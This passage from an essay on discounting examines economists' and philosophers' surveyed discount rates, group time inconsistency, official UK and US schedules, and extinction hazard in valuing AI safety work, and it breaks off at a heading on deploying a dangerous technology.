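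Mogensen replies that societies needn't be consistent because their members change. This reply is stronger the longer a government takes to reverse itself. *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* allows that individuals may be required to be consistent if they are sufficiently unified over time, though it notes that Parfit's view of personal identity casts doubt even on that. With Mogensen's floor of 1/500 in place of 0.2, the planner choosing between 100 deaths and 150 deaths twenty years later would favour the 150 only if the earlier deaths were more than about 170 years away. Nobody who made such a plan would be alive to reverse it, so Mogensen's reply is convincing in that case. It is much weaker for a government that favours the living over the unborn, which can reverse itself within three years, as in Broome's example, when most of its officials and nearly all of its citizens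 are the same people.

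## Disagreement about the rate and inconsistent group decisions

Members of cabinets, regulators' boards and company boards may disagree about the discount rate. Even if every member is consistent over time, a group that averages its members' views can abandon its own plans.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked economists what discount rate governments should use for projects that affect later generations. They found 627 possible experts through papers on discounting in leading journals. In 2014, 197 of them replied, and 185 of those gave numbers. The survey asked them to imagine advising an international organisation that needed single worldwide figures for more than a hundred years ahead. Respondents forecast growth and the risk-free interest rate, and recommended values for ρ, η and the discount rate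 on goods, r. They also gave the lowest and highest r they would be comfortable with.

For *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers in 2016 and 2017. They found only 46 with relevant expertise, of whom 29 replied and only 15 gave numbers. Many respondents were reluctant to reduce the problem to a few parameters.

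| | Economists, median | Economists, mean | Philosophers, median | Philosophers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| η | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Growth | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| r | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The two groups largely agree on r. A rate of 2 per cent was acceptable to 77 per cent of the economists and to ten of the eleven philosophers who answered that question. The typical philosopher had a lower ρ and a higher η than the typical economist, and these differences roughly cancel out. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's median values of ρ and η into a climate model, the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'.

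This agreement is much less useful for decisions about extinction, because the weight of future lives depends on ρ. About 64 per cent of the philosophers and 25 per cent of the economists set ρ at zero, but some economists set it as high as 8 per cent. A life a century from now has a weight of 1 if ρ is zero, 0.61 at the economists' median and 0.0003 at 8 per cent. The safety work discussed earlier, which lowers the chance of imminent extinction by one percentage point and gives up half a year of present wellbeing, is worth doing at any ρ below 2 per cent. Its benefit equals two years of present wellbeing at the economists' median, but only an eighth of a year at 8 per cent.

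Some of this disagreement may be about the risk that humanity won't survive rather than about lateness itself. That risk was the most common reason given by the experts who argued for a positive ρ, and one economist suggested about 0.2 per cent for catastrophic risk. Only fourteen philosophers gave a value for ρ, and the median among the ten who also gave a value for η was 0.075 per cent rather than zero.

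An analyst also cannot work out an expert's ρ from the r she recommends. Drupp and colleagues applied the Ramsey rule to each economist's own answers and got an average of 3.5 per cent, above the 2.3 per cent the economists recommended. The two figures matched for only 36 of them. Many of the others had adjusted for things the simple rule leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of natural goods. The experts also differed over how far to rely on markets. An economist who relied only on forecast market returns would typically recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice towards future generations.

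### Averaging discount factors

Weitzman (1998) argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that someone who has to combine these opinions should average the discount factors, not the rates. He had in mind a planner who doesn't know what capital will earn in the distant future. A technology nobody can yet imagine might bring very fast growth, or pollution and crowding might make progress disappointing. An extra dollar in a hundred years is worth a different amount today in each scenario, and the planner should use the average of those amounts.

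Suppose rates of 1 and 5 per cent are equally likely:

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.050 | 0.0000003 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

The effective rate starts near 3 per cent and falls towards 1 per cent. After a century, the 5 per cent scenario contributes less than 2 per cent of the average weight, so from then on the average depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent scenario.

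Weitzman's proof generalises this. If scenario j has probability p_j and a constant rate r_j, the average weight at t is A(t) = Σ p_j e^(−r_j t). A falls at an effective rate equal to the average of the rates r_j, weighted by p_j e^(−r_j t). Relative to the weight of the scenario with the lowest rate, r₁, every other scenario's weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−(r_j − r₁)t), which goes to zero. The effective rate therefore approaches r₁, however unlikely that scenario was at the start.

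This also removes an implication of constant discounting that troubled Weitzman. At a constant discount rate of 3 per cent, a catastrophe in four centuries matters only a twentieth as much as one in three centuries, but he thought almost nobody feels that way about such distant events. With the averaged weights, the later catastrophe matters more than a third as much as the earlier one.

Averaging discount factors instead of rates can also reverse a decision about extinction. In the safety work example, humanity's future is worth 100 years of present wellbeing at a ρ of 1 per cent and 20 years at 5 per cent. The average of these values is 60 years, but the average rate, 3 per cent, gives 33 years. The safety work is worth 0.6 of a year if the evaluator averages factors and 0.33 if she averages rates. The work requires giving up half a year of present wellbeing, so it should go ahead only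 if she averages factors.

In 2001, Weitzman applied the method to a survey of 2,160 economists, whose recommended rates had a mean of 3.96 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. The answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, a bell shape with a long tail to the right, so he called the method "gamma discounting". For a gamma distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effective rate t years ahead is

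μ / (1 + (σ²/μ)t)

With the survey's figures, the formula gives a discount rate of about 1.9 per cent at 50 years and 1.2 per cent at 100. It has the same form as the hyperbolic discounter's rate of 0.2/(1 + 0.2t), even though every economist in the survey recommended a single constant rate.

People who recommend a high rate give the distant future almost no weight, so they have little influence on how distant events rank under the average. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) uses Milgrom's description of the very long run as "a dictatorship of the patient". Applying the method to the economists' values of ρ in the later survey would keep the weight of future wellbeing at or above 0.25, because a quarter of the economists chose zero.

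### Uncertain facts and conflicting values

Weitzman's 1998 argument is about an unknown fact, whereas his 2001 survey collected opinions. Mintz-Woo points out in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* (2021) that enough economic data could in principle settle the growth rate, but not ρ or η, which are matters of value. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) deals only with a factual question. It uses two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how much uncertainty about future rates should lower the discount rate for distant effects, given that high or low interest rates tend to persist.

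This difference affects how to combine the answers. Suppose Weitzman's 2,160 economists were all forecasting the same number and made independent errors. Their average would be accurate to within about 0.06 of a percentage point, so the effective rate would still be about 3.96 per cent after a century. If they were instead stating their values, asking more people would not narrow the spread, and the effective rate would fall to 1.2 per cent. Drupp and colleagues cite Freeman and Groom (2015), who showed that the right way to weight the answers depends on which kind of disagreement they express. Real forecasters share data and theories, so their errors are not independent. Treating the answers as forecasts would therefore probably give an effective rate between these two.

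Suppose a planner will have to choose between 100 units of wellbeing in year 50 and 150 in year 70, and that the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. Today the later option is worth more, at 39.5 against 34.4. If she discovers by year 50 that the rate is 1 per cent, she should still wait, because the 150 will then be worth 123. If she discovers that it is 5 per cent, she should take the 100, because the 150 will be worth only 55. Her best plan is to leave the choice open until she knows the rate, and that plan is worth 41.3 today. She isn't inconsistent if she then changes her mind, because she has learned something. But if two people disagree about ρ, they could wait the same fifty years without discovering which of them was right.

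Economists dispute Weitzman's rule even when the uncertainty is about facts. A dollar invested for a century grows to about $2.70 at 1 per cent and $148 at 5 per cent. The average is about $76, equivalent to growth at a constant 4.3 per cent. A planner who averages future values demands a return of 4.3 per cent from a project that pays off in a century, while one who averages present values, as Weitzman's rule does, demands only 1.7 per cent. Gollier, in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, shows that no social preference within the standard discounted expected utility framework supports Weitzman's rule in general. He bases long-term rates on how interest rates and consumption are likely to vary together, because an extra dollar is worth more in futures where people are poor.

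Averaging weights on wellbeing involves a different choice of starting point. Weitzman's method gives every opinion a weight of 1 on the present, so people who disagree about ρ have equal influence today. If they reset those weights to 1 in fifty years, they would get a different ranking.

### How consistent members form an inconsistent group

Suppose a regulator's board has two members, one using a ρ of 1 per cent and the other 5 per cent. The board must choose between releasing an AI system on a given date, for a gain of 100 units of wellbeing, and releasing a safer version twenty years later, for a gain of 150. It ranks the options by averaging its members' valuations.

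| Option | Member at 1% | Member at 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 in 20 years | 123 | 55 | 89 |
| 100 in 50 years | 60.7 | 8.2 | 34.4 |
| 150 in 70 years | 74.5 | 4.5 | 39.5 |

The board prefers to release the system if the first date is now, but prefers to wait if both dates are fifty years further off. Its preference changes even though the patient member always wants to wait and the impatient member always wants to release. When the choice is fifty years away, waiting means a gain of 13.8 for the patient member and a loss of only 3.7 for the impatient one, who cares little about anything so distant. Once the first date arrives, the gain is 23 and the loss is 45. The board would switch from waiting to releasing about 17 years before the first date.

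Several economists have shown that this is a general problem. Zuber (2011) found that social preferences which respect unanimous agreement and ignore the past can be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv (2015) considered groups whose members all experience the same stream of outcomes and all discount at constant rates, but not at the same rate. They proved that no way of combining the members' preferences can meet all of these conditions:

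- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- No single member's preferences always decide the outcome.
- The group is time consistent.

The theorem takes for granted that the group's preferences are also time invariant, so they depend only on how far away outcomes are.

A group that adds up its members' discounted wellbeing can make inconsistent plans because, as Strotz showed, only a constant discount rate keeps plans stable. If two members have positive weights a and b and discount at constant rates ρ₁ and ρ₂, the group's weight on wellbeing at time t is ae^(−ρ₁t) + be^(−ρ₂t). This falls at a constant rate only if ρ₁ = ρ₂. When the rates differ, changing a and b changes when the group reverses its plans, but the inconsistency remains unless one of the weights is zero.

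Jackson and Yariv also tested this in a 2014 laboratory study in which people chose outcomes for others whose discount rates differed. About three-quarters of these "social planners" were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent.

The condition that everyone shares the same outcomes matters because, without it, members who disagree about when to spend money can lend to each other, so that the impatient ones spend early and the patient ones later. The board can't do this with a dangerous AI system, since releasing it exposes every member to the same risk on the same date.

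Voting doesn't solve the problem either, because Jackson and Yariv showed that voting rules without a dictator can lead to cycles. Suppose three members use a ρ of about 8, 3.5 and 1.1 per cent. They give wellbeing twenty years from now weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and wellbeing forty years from now weights of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64.

| Plan | Member at 8% | Member at 3.5% | Member at 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
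| A: 55 now, 200 in 20 years | 95 | 155 | 215 |
| B: 300 in 20 years | 60 | 150 | 240 |
| C: 97 now, 200 in 40 years | 105 | 147 | 225 |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan the board adopts, a majority would vote to replace it with another, so the outcome may depend on which proposal the chair puts to a vote last.

### What it costs a group to be consistent

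The two-member board might settle on a compromise rate of 3 per cent. A constant rate would make it consistent, but it could then reject plans that both members want. Suppose a plan brings 5 units of wellbeing now, takes away 60 in fifty years and brings 100 in a hundred years. It is worth 5.4 to the patient member and 0.7 to the impatient one, so both favour it. At 3 per cent it is worth −3.4, so the board would reject it. The impatient member likes the plan for its immediate gain, and the patient one mostly for its final gain. At 3 per cent, the final gain is discounted so heavily that the two gains together are smaller than the loss in fifty years.

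The board could instead let one member decide. It would then never reject a plan that both members favoured or reverse itself, but the other member's view would count only when the first was indifferent. In a political system, however, each election may change who decides. During Donald Trump's first term, the official American estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide fell to $7 or less, and under Joe Biden it rose to $190. The Cato Institute attributes much of the difference to different discount rates. A ten-year delay in deploying an AI system would span at least two presidential elections.

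Another way to avoid inconsistency is to give up time invariance, an option Millner and Heal explored in 2018. The board could tie its members' weights to calendar dates by continuing to use the averages it calculated at the start. After fifty years, the patient member would then have 88 per cent of the influence on its decisions, since her weight for that year is 0.607 and the other member's is 0.082. The board would value the 150 at about 115 and keep to its plan to wait. After a hundred years, the patient member would have 98 per cent of the influence. The impatient member might agree to this at the start because she cares little about such distant decisions, but she or her successor would have almost no say when those decisions were made. The board would also have to explain why its members had equal influence only in its first year. A new board with the same opinions would start again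 from equal weights and choose the 100.

Feng and Ke (2018) weakened the unanimity condition instead. They required the planner to follow a preference only if everyone in every generation shares it, including people not yet born. The planner can then discount at a constant rate without ignoring anyone. If the planning horizon is long enough, though, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual. For the two-member board, this means a rate below 1 per cent. Suppose the board uses 0.5 per cent and must choose between 100 now and 115 in twenty years. Both members prefer the 100, since the 115 is worth 94 to one and 42 to the other. The board values the 115 at 104 and chooses to wait. It has overruled all of its current members, though it can argue that people alive in twenty years would prefer the 115.

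Which of these drawbacks is acceptable depends partly on what the disagreement is about. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) think that some ethical disagreements about discounting can't be resolved, so they prefer combining the different views to picking one. They found that all the methods they reviewed lead to very low risk-free rates for the long run. But a group that agrees on a low long-run rate may still reverse its plans as dates come closer.

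### Official rates in Britain and the United States

The British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, the Green Book, uses a falling schedule. Its 2020 edition sets these standard rates:

| Years from the start of the appraisal | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% |
| 126–200 | 2.0% |
| 201–300 | 1.5% |
| Over 300 | 1.0% |

The initial 3.5 per cent comes from the Ramsey rule. Growth accounts for 2 percentage points, catastrophic risk for 1 and pure time preference for 0.5. The rate falls because the Treasury is uncertain about these components in the long run. A benefit in 300 years has a weight of about 0.0014, more than 40 times what it would be at a constant 3.5 per cent.

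In the United States, the main guidance is Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issues for analysing regulations. The 2003 version told agencies to use constant rates of 3 and 7 per cent, though it allowed a further calculation at a lower rate when effects reached later generations. According to Nesje and colleagues, moving from 3 to 7 per cent cut the estimated damage from carbon dioxide by a factor of seven in the model that the first Trump administration used. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, considered whether the United States should replace constant rates with a falling schedule, as Britain and France had done. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 lowered the standard rate to 2 per cent and allowed lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003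 one.

A constant rate keeps an agency's plans consistent for as long as the agency keeps that rate. The British schedule doesn't if analysts restart the count of years at each appraisal. Suppose a department can have a benefit of 100 in forty years or 190 in sixty. Today the schedule applies 3 per cent to every year between those dates, so the 190 is worth 105 at the earlier date, and the department plans to wait. In forty years, a new appraisal will apply 3.5 per cent to the same twenty years. The 190 will then be worth 95, so the department will take the 100. Its preference would switch after about 21 years, because enough of the twenty years between the two benefits would by then fall in the 3.5 per cent band.

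The Treasury could avoid this by attaching the rates to calendar years. If it started the schedule in 2026, the 3 per cent rate would apply from 2057 to 2101, and an official appraising a project in 2060 would begin at 3 per cent. The Treasury could still revise the rates when it had new evidence about growth or risk. If it restarts the schedule at every appraisal, it assumes that officials in 2060 will be as unsure about the decades after 2060 as officials now are about the decades after 2026, whatever they learn in the meantime.

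## The chance of extinction as a reason to discount

An evaluator who counts everyone's wellbeing equally at every date still has a reason to give the year 2500 less weight than this year, because nobody may be alive by then. If humanity has a 62 per cent chance of lasting that long, a benefit to the people of 2500 has 62 per cent of the expected value it would have if they were certain to exist. The extinction hazard, h, is the yearly probability that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. With a constant h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), so this reason for discounting produces an exponential curve like the one for pure time preference.

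Stern discounted future wellbeing only for the chance of extinction. He put this at 0.1 per cent a year, which gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. He thought even this hazard seemed high, given how long humanity has already lasted. A species that always faced it would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, and humans have been around for roughly 300,000. A hazard of 0.1 per cent therefore only makes sense if most of it comes from new dangers, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI.

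Although h and ρ have the same effect on a discount factor, they mean different things. Someone who discounts only for h thinks that wellbeing in 2500 matters fully if it happens. Suppose she adopts a policy with a gain of 100 now and a loss of 150 in 500 years, and she counts the loss as 91 because humanity may be extinct by then. If humanity survives, people in 2526 may wish she had decided otherwise, but they can agree that she made a reasonable bet. Broome's objection to temporal relativity doesn't apply to her, because she and they have the same values and differ only in what they know. Human actions such as safety research can also change h, but they can't lower ρ.

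### The value of the whole future

Suppose humanity enjoys a constant amount of wellbeing, u, in every year that it exists. Wellbeing at t has the weight e^(−ρt) for lateness and e^(−ht) for the chance that anyone is there. Adding up all future years gives

V = ∫₀^∞ u e^(−(ρ + h)t) dt = u/(ρ + h)

The value of the future, V, is therefore 1/(ρ + h) years of present wellbeing. If a decision carries an immediate, one-off risk of extinction, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of V.

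| ρ | h | Value of the future, in years of present wellbeing | Value of removing one percentage point of immediate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 years |
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 1 year |
| 1.5% | 0.1% | 62.5 | 0.6 years |
| 1.5% | 1% | 40 | 0.4 years |

With no pure time preference, the estimate of h matters a great deal, since a tenfold increase in the hazard makes the future worth a tenth as much. With ρ at 1.5 per cent, the same increase lowers that value by only about a third, because the evaluator already gives little weight to the centuries that humanity might not reach.

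The formula also assumes that total wellbeing doesn't grow. If population growth raises it by a constant proportion n each year, the value becomes u/(ρ + h − n), which is infinite once n reaches ρ + h. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent and a ρ of zero, permanent population growth of only 0.1 per cent a year would make the value infinite. Nobody thinks a population can grow for ever on one planet, but the value of the future depends heavily on how large we assume the population will be.

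### Why it makes little difference that the danger is close

Discounting can matter a good deal for AI even if the catastrophe would come within a few years. With ρ at 1.5 per cent, a harm ten years away keeps 86 per cent of its weight. For a harm that is over quickly, such as a long power cut, that 14 per cent reduction is the whole effect of pure time preference, but if the losses continue, the later ones are discounted more.

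If extinction happened in ten years, most of the losses would come much later. With h at 0.1 per cent and no pure time preference, half of the lost value lies more than 690 years after the catastrophe. Raising ρ to 1.5 per cent cuts the value of the lost future sixteenfold, from 1,000 years of wellbeing to 62.5. Discounting over the ten years before the catastrophe cuts it by a further 14 per cent, to about 54. Nearly all the effect of ρ therefore comes from discounting the centuries after the catastrophe, and ρ would reduce the loss almost as much if the catastrophe were due tomorrow.

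The discount rate matters much less to someone who counts only people alive today. If those people have forty years left on average, extinction tomorrow would be a loss of forty years per person with ρ at zero, and the equivalent of about thirty with ρ at 1.5 per cent. So a developer who says the discount rate is unimportant because AI is arriving soon is probably leaving out future generations.

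### Growiec and Prettner's paradox

People also discount their own futures because they may die. Growiec and Prettner ask whether the possibility that everyone dies at once has the same effect. In their model, each person dies with a constant yearly probability m, whatever their age, and humanity ends with a constant yearly probability h. The model leaves out every other reason to discount.

A selfish person has no reason to distinguish the risk of human extinction from her risk of dying of other causes, since either would kill her. If the yearly chances of these are h and m, her yearly discount factor is (1 − h)(1 − m). Someone who cares about her whole family line also values the lives of those born after her. If the birth rate is b, her factor is (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b). When births replace deaths, the last two factors cancel, leaving 1 − h. She then discounts only for the risk of extinction,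 because her descendants can still enjoy the future if she dies of other causes.

The result is the same for a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing, if the time horizon is long enough. In a constant population, it also holds for someone who cares about average rather than total wellbeing in each period. It doesn't hold under what Growiec and Prettner call the "selfish gene" perspective, where a birth doesn't fully make up for a death because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. They represent this with a parameter α between 0 and 1, and the factor in a constant population is (1 − h)(1 − m)^(1 − α).

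The table applies these factors to an invented case with a constant population, a death rate of 1.25 per cent (a life expectancy of about 80 years) and an α of one half. It shows the value, in years, of a constant stream of wellbeing when h is 0.1 per cent and when h is 1.1 per cent.

| What the evaluator cares about | Discount factor | Value at h = 0.1% | Value at h = 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only herself | (1 − h)(1 − m) | 74 | 43 |
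| Her genes | (1 − h)(1 − m)^(1 − α) | 138 | 58 |
| Her family line, or everyone | 1 − h | 1,000 | 91 |

More altruistic people start out far more patient than less altruistic people, but learning that extinction is more likely reduces the value they place on the future by a much larger proportion. Growiec and Prettner conclude that bad news about humanity's survival should make people at least as impatient as equally bad news about their own health would, and more impatient if they care about their descendants.

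Growiec and Prettner argue that, paradoxically, accepting that extinction is likely can raise the risk of it. People who accept this become more impatient and less willing to pay now for safety later, and lower investment in safety raises the risk further. Societies may therefore neglect the risk either because they dismiss it, as governments have tended to do with dangers that have never materialised, or because they take it seriously and care less about the future. Growiec and Prettner suggest that binding international agreements, including coordination on AI safety, could counteract this.

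The impatience comes from uncertainty about survival. If everyone knew that humanity would end in 2100, the years after 2100 would have no weight. But in the model, people would discount each year before then only for their own chance of dying, so knowing the end date would give them no reason to prefer 2030 to 2031.

### Whether prevention escapes the paradox

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a particular measure will lower the hazard, they can approve it and at the same time become more patient. This is a large exception, because lowering the hazard is what prevention is supposed to do. The paradox is most convincing for investments that leave the hazard alone, such as a sea wall that will protect a city in two centuries. For measures against extinction itself, the result depends on how they change the hazard. With ρ at zero, the value formula gives these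 gains, in years of present wellbeing:

| Measure | If h is now 0.2% | If h is now 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Removes one percentage point of an extra, immediate risk | 5 | 1 |
| Removes all extinction risk for one year | 1 | 1 |
| Lowers h permanently by 0.1 points | 500 | 11 |
| Lowers h permanently to 0.1% | 500 | 900 |

Removing an immediate risk, or slightly reducing the permanent hazard, is worth less in the more dangerous world, because humanity will probably die of something else before long. Growiec and Prettner are right that greater danger weakens the incentive in these cases. But a measure that removes most of the danger is worth more when the danger is greater. If AI accounted for nine-tenths of a permanent 1 per cent annual hazard, making AI safe would be worth 900 years of everyone's wellbeing.

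The paradox mainly explains why people might neglect extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner derive it from a model and don't test whether people who fear extinction actually invest less in preventing it. They don't recommend neglect, and in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) they conclude that society is investing far too little in AI safety. Their numerical results, however, are extremely sensitive to how averse people are to risk.

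### Thorstad's challenge and the hope of safer times

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad used similar arithmetic against people who believe both that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He argued that these beliefs are in tension if the risk stays high.

His point is easiest to see for a measure that removes all extinction risk for the next hundred years, after which the risk returns to its old level. If ρ is zero and wellbeing is constant, humanity gets a guaranteed century and then faces the same future it faces now. The measure is therefore worth one century of wellbeing, whether the yearly hazard is 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. Halving the risk for that century is worth half as much. A century of life for eight billion people is worth a great deal, but far less than the millions of years that advocates of reducing extinction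 risk often have in mind.

This needn't change a decision about AI. With ρ at zero, the safety work in the earlier example is still worth doing unless the continuing hazard exceeds 2 per cent a year. A hazard that high would leave humanity less than a 14 per cent chance of surviving a century.

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay high. Perhaps humanity is going through a dangerous period in which its technology has outgrown its ability to control it, and will be much safer if it gets through. In that case, surviving the next few decades brings a very long future within reach. How much this helps depends on how long the danger lasts and how far it then falls:

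| Yearly hazard | Value of the future with ρ at 0 | With ρ at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for ever | 100 years | 40 years |
| 1% for 50 years, then 0.1% | 646 | 46 |
| 1% for 50 years, then 0.01% | 6,105 | 48 |
| 1% for 500 years, then 0.01% | 167 | 40 |

A short dangerous period followed by great safety multiplies the value of the future by about sixty. If the danger lasts five centuries, most of that gain disappears, since humanity would have less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching safety. Thorstad accepts that a short period of danger would answer his argument, but he doubts there is good evidence for one.

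Growth economics offers one reason for optimism. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, describe a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which extinction risk first rises and then falls. As people get richer, they benefit less from extra consumption, so it becomes worthwhile to spend more on staying alive. But risk follows this path in the model when society makes the best choices available to it. If companies and countries compete to deploy AI first, the world might spend too little on safety, even if it could easily afford more.

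Even a small chance of safer times can make the future much more valuable. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the hazard will fall from 1 to 0.01 per cent after fifty years, and a 90 per cent chance that it will stay at 1 per cent. The future is then worth about 700 years, and removing one percentage point of immediate risk is worth seven years, compared with one year if the hazard were certain to stay at 1 per cent. This is a strong reply to Thorstad if the evaluator can defend the 10 per cent. With ρ at 1.5 per cent, however, the dispute hardly matters, because even certainty about safer times raises the value of the future only from 40 years to 48.

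### Discounting for an unknown hazard

Nobody knows the true hazard rate h, and this uncertainty makes the discount rate fall over time. If humanity survives for centuries, h was probably low, so low values of h largely determine the discount rate for the distant future. Economists dispute Weitzman's method of averaging discount factors when it is applied to returns on capital. For extinction, the method follows from ordinary probability, because the chance of surviving to a given date is the average of the chances under each possible value of h, weighted by how likely that value is.

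Peter Sozou worked out a neat case in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998). He was interested in why people and animals discount hyperbolically when a reward they are waiting for might disappear, but the mathematics also applies to extinction. Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, and the evaluator's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that lower hazards are more probable than higher ones. Averaging over all of them, the chance of surviving t years is

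S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic curve that led an earlier evaluator to abandon her plan to delay deployment. With k at 1 per cent, the effective hazard is 1 per cent now, 0.5 per cent after a century and 0.25 per cent after three centuries.

Yet this evaluator can keep to her plans. Suppose she must choose between a benefit of 100 in fifty years and one of 115 in seventy. Today, humanity's chance of surviving to the first date is 0.667, and its chance of surviving to the second is 0.588. If humanity reaches the first date, its chance of reaching the second is 0.588/0.667, or 0.882. On the first date, she therefore values the 115 at 101.5, which is more than 100, so she plans to wait.

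After surviving fifty years, she has evidence that the hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, her beliefs about it still follow an exponential distribution, but the mean has fallen from 1 per cent to k/(1 + 50k), or 0.67 per cent. Her chance of surviving another twenty years is now 1/(1 + 0.0067 × 20), which is again 0.882, so she waits as planned. If she forgot to update and started again from a mean of 1 per cent, she would put that chance at 0.833, value the 115 at 96, and take the 100.

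The planner stays consistent even though she learns from humanity's survival. She can make the later choice only if humanity has survived, so her original plan already took that lesson into account. Officials who restart a falling schedule of discount rates at every appraisal can't use Sozou's argument unless they also lower the starting rate as the years pass.

Beliefs of exactly this shape include hazards as close to zero as you like, which makes the expected length of the future infinite. Setting a minimum hazard above zero, however small, avoids the problem.

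### What interest rates reveal about AI

Chow and colleagues argue that expecting transformative AI should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, whether people expect it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, and no reason if they expect extinction, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

With the extinction hazard written separately as h, the Ramsey rule becomes r = ρ + h + ηg. In one example, ρ and growth are both 1 per cent and η is 1, which gives a real rate of 2 per cent. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent a year, the example's threshold for transformative AI that goes well, the rate would be 31 per cent. With growth still at 1 per cent, a yearly extinction hazard of 10 per cent would give a rate of 12 per cent.

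In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Their paper supports the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds and with forecasts for 89 countries. They acknowledge exceptions. Greater uncertainty about future consumption makes people save more, which lowers rates. New kinds of goods might also keep extra consumption valuable however rich people become, in which case even very fast growth wouldn't raise rates.

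Later evidence doesn't fit the simple prediction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading developers released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 dates when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their median date for general AI. The pattern held in many checks, but some stricter tests over the longest period found no statistically significant effect.

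In a standard model with η at 2, the average release would mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an economy so abundant that money no longer matters. Over all 30 releases, the drop in the yearly chance adds up to 2.93 points. If that figure is taken literally, investors must have started with a yearly chance at least that high, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi find the estimates surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

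One test of whether fear of extinction could explain all of the change in bond prices compares an ordinary government bond with an inflation-linked one that matures on the same day. Both are worthless if nobody is left to be paid, so a change in the chance of extinction should change both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change for long maturities, so something else must have changed too, possibly expected inflation.

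AI might lower yields without making anyone pessimistic about growth, by shifting wealth towards people who save more or by making shareholders richer relative to people who buy safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi find little change in the price of insurance against an American default. The type of model also seems to matter. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

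Real rates have risen since 2020, as someone who expects transformative AI soon might predict. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the American natural rate, the real short-term rate once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point. But their four estimates of that rate fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points in three-day windows around AI news. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. A Reuters columnist attributes higher long-term yields partly to heavy spending on AI. Such spending could raise rates by increasing demand for capital, even if investors had no view about extinction.

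Interest rates therefore give no usable estimate of h at present. Even if fear of AI clearly raised them, they would be a dangerous guide to policy. An agency that took its discount rate from the bond market would then give future lives less weight, and so put a lower value on work to make AI safer. To avoid this, it would have to follow Beard and Kaczmarek's advice to take the risk from AI out of the discount rate and count it as a cost of deployment.

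## Whether to deploy: growth, longer lives and the acceptable risk

Even without a good estimate of the danger from AI, one can ask how much danger its benefits would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses two simple models to study whether to deploy AI. Here, h stands for the yearly risk of extinction while AI is running, which Jones writes as δ, because many economists use δ for a discount rate. The rate at which extra consumption loses its value is η here and γ in Jones's paper.

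### How long to run a dangerous technology

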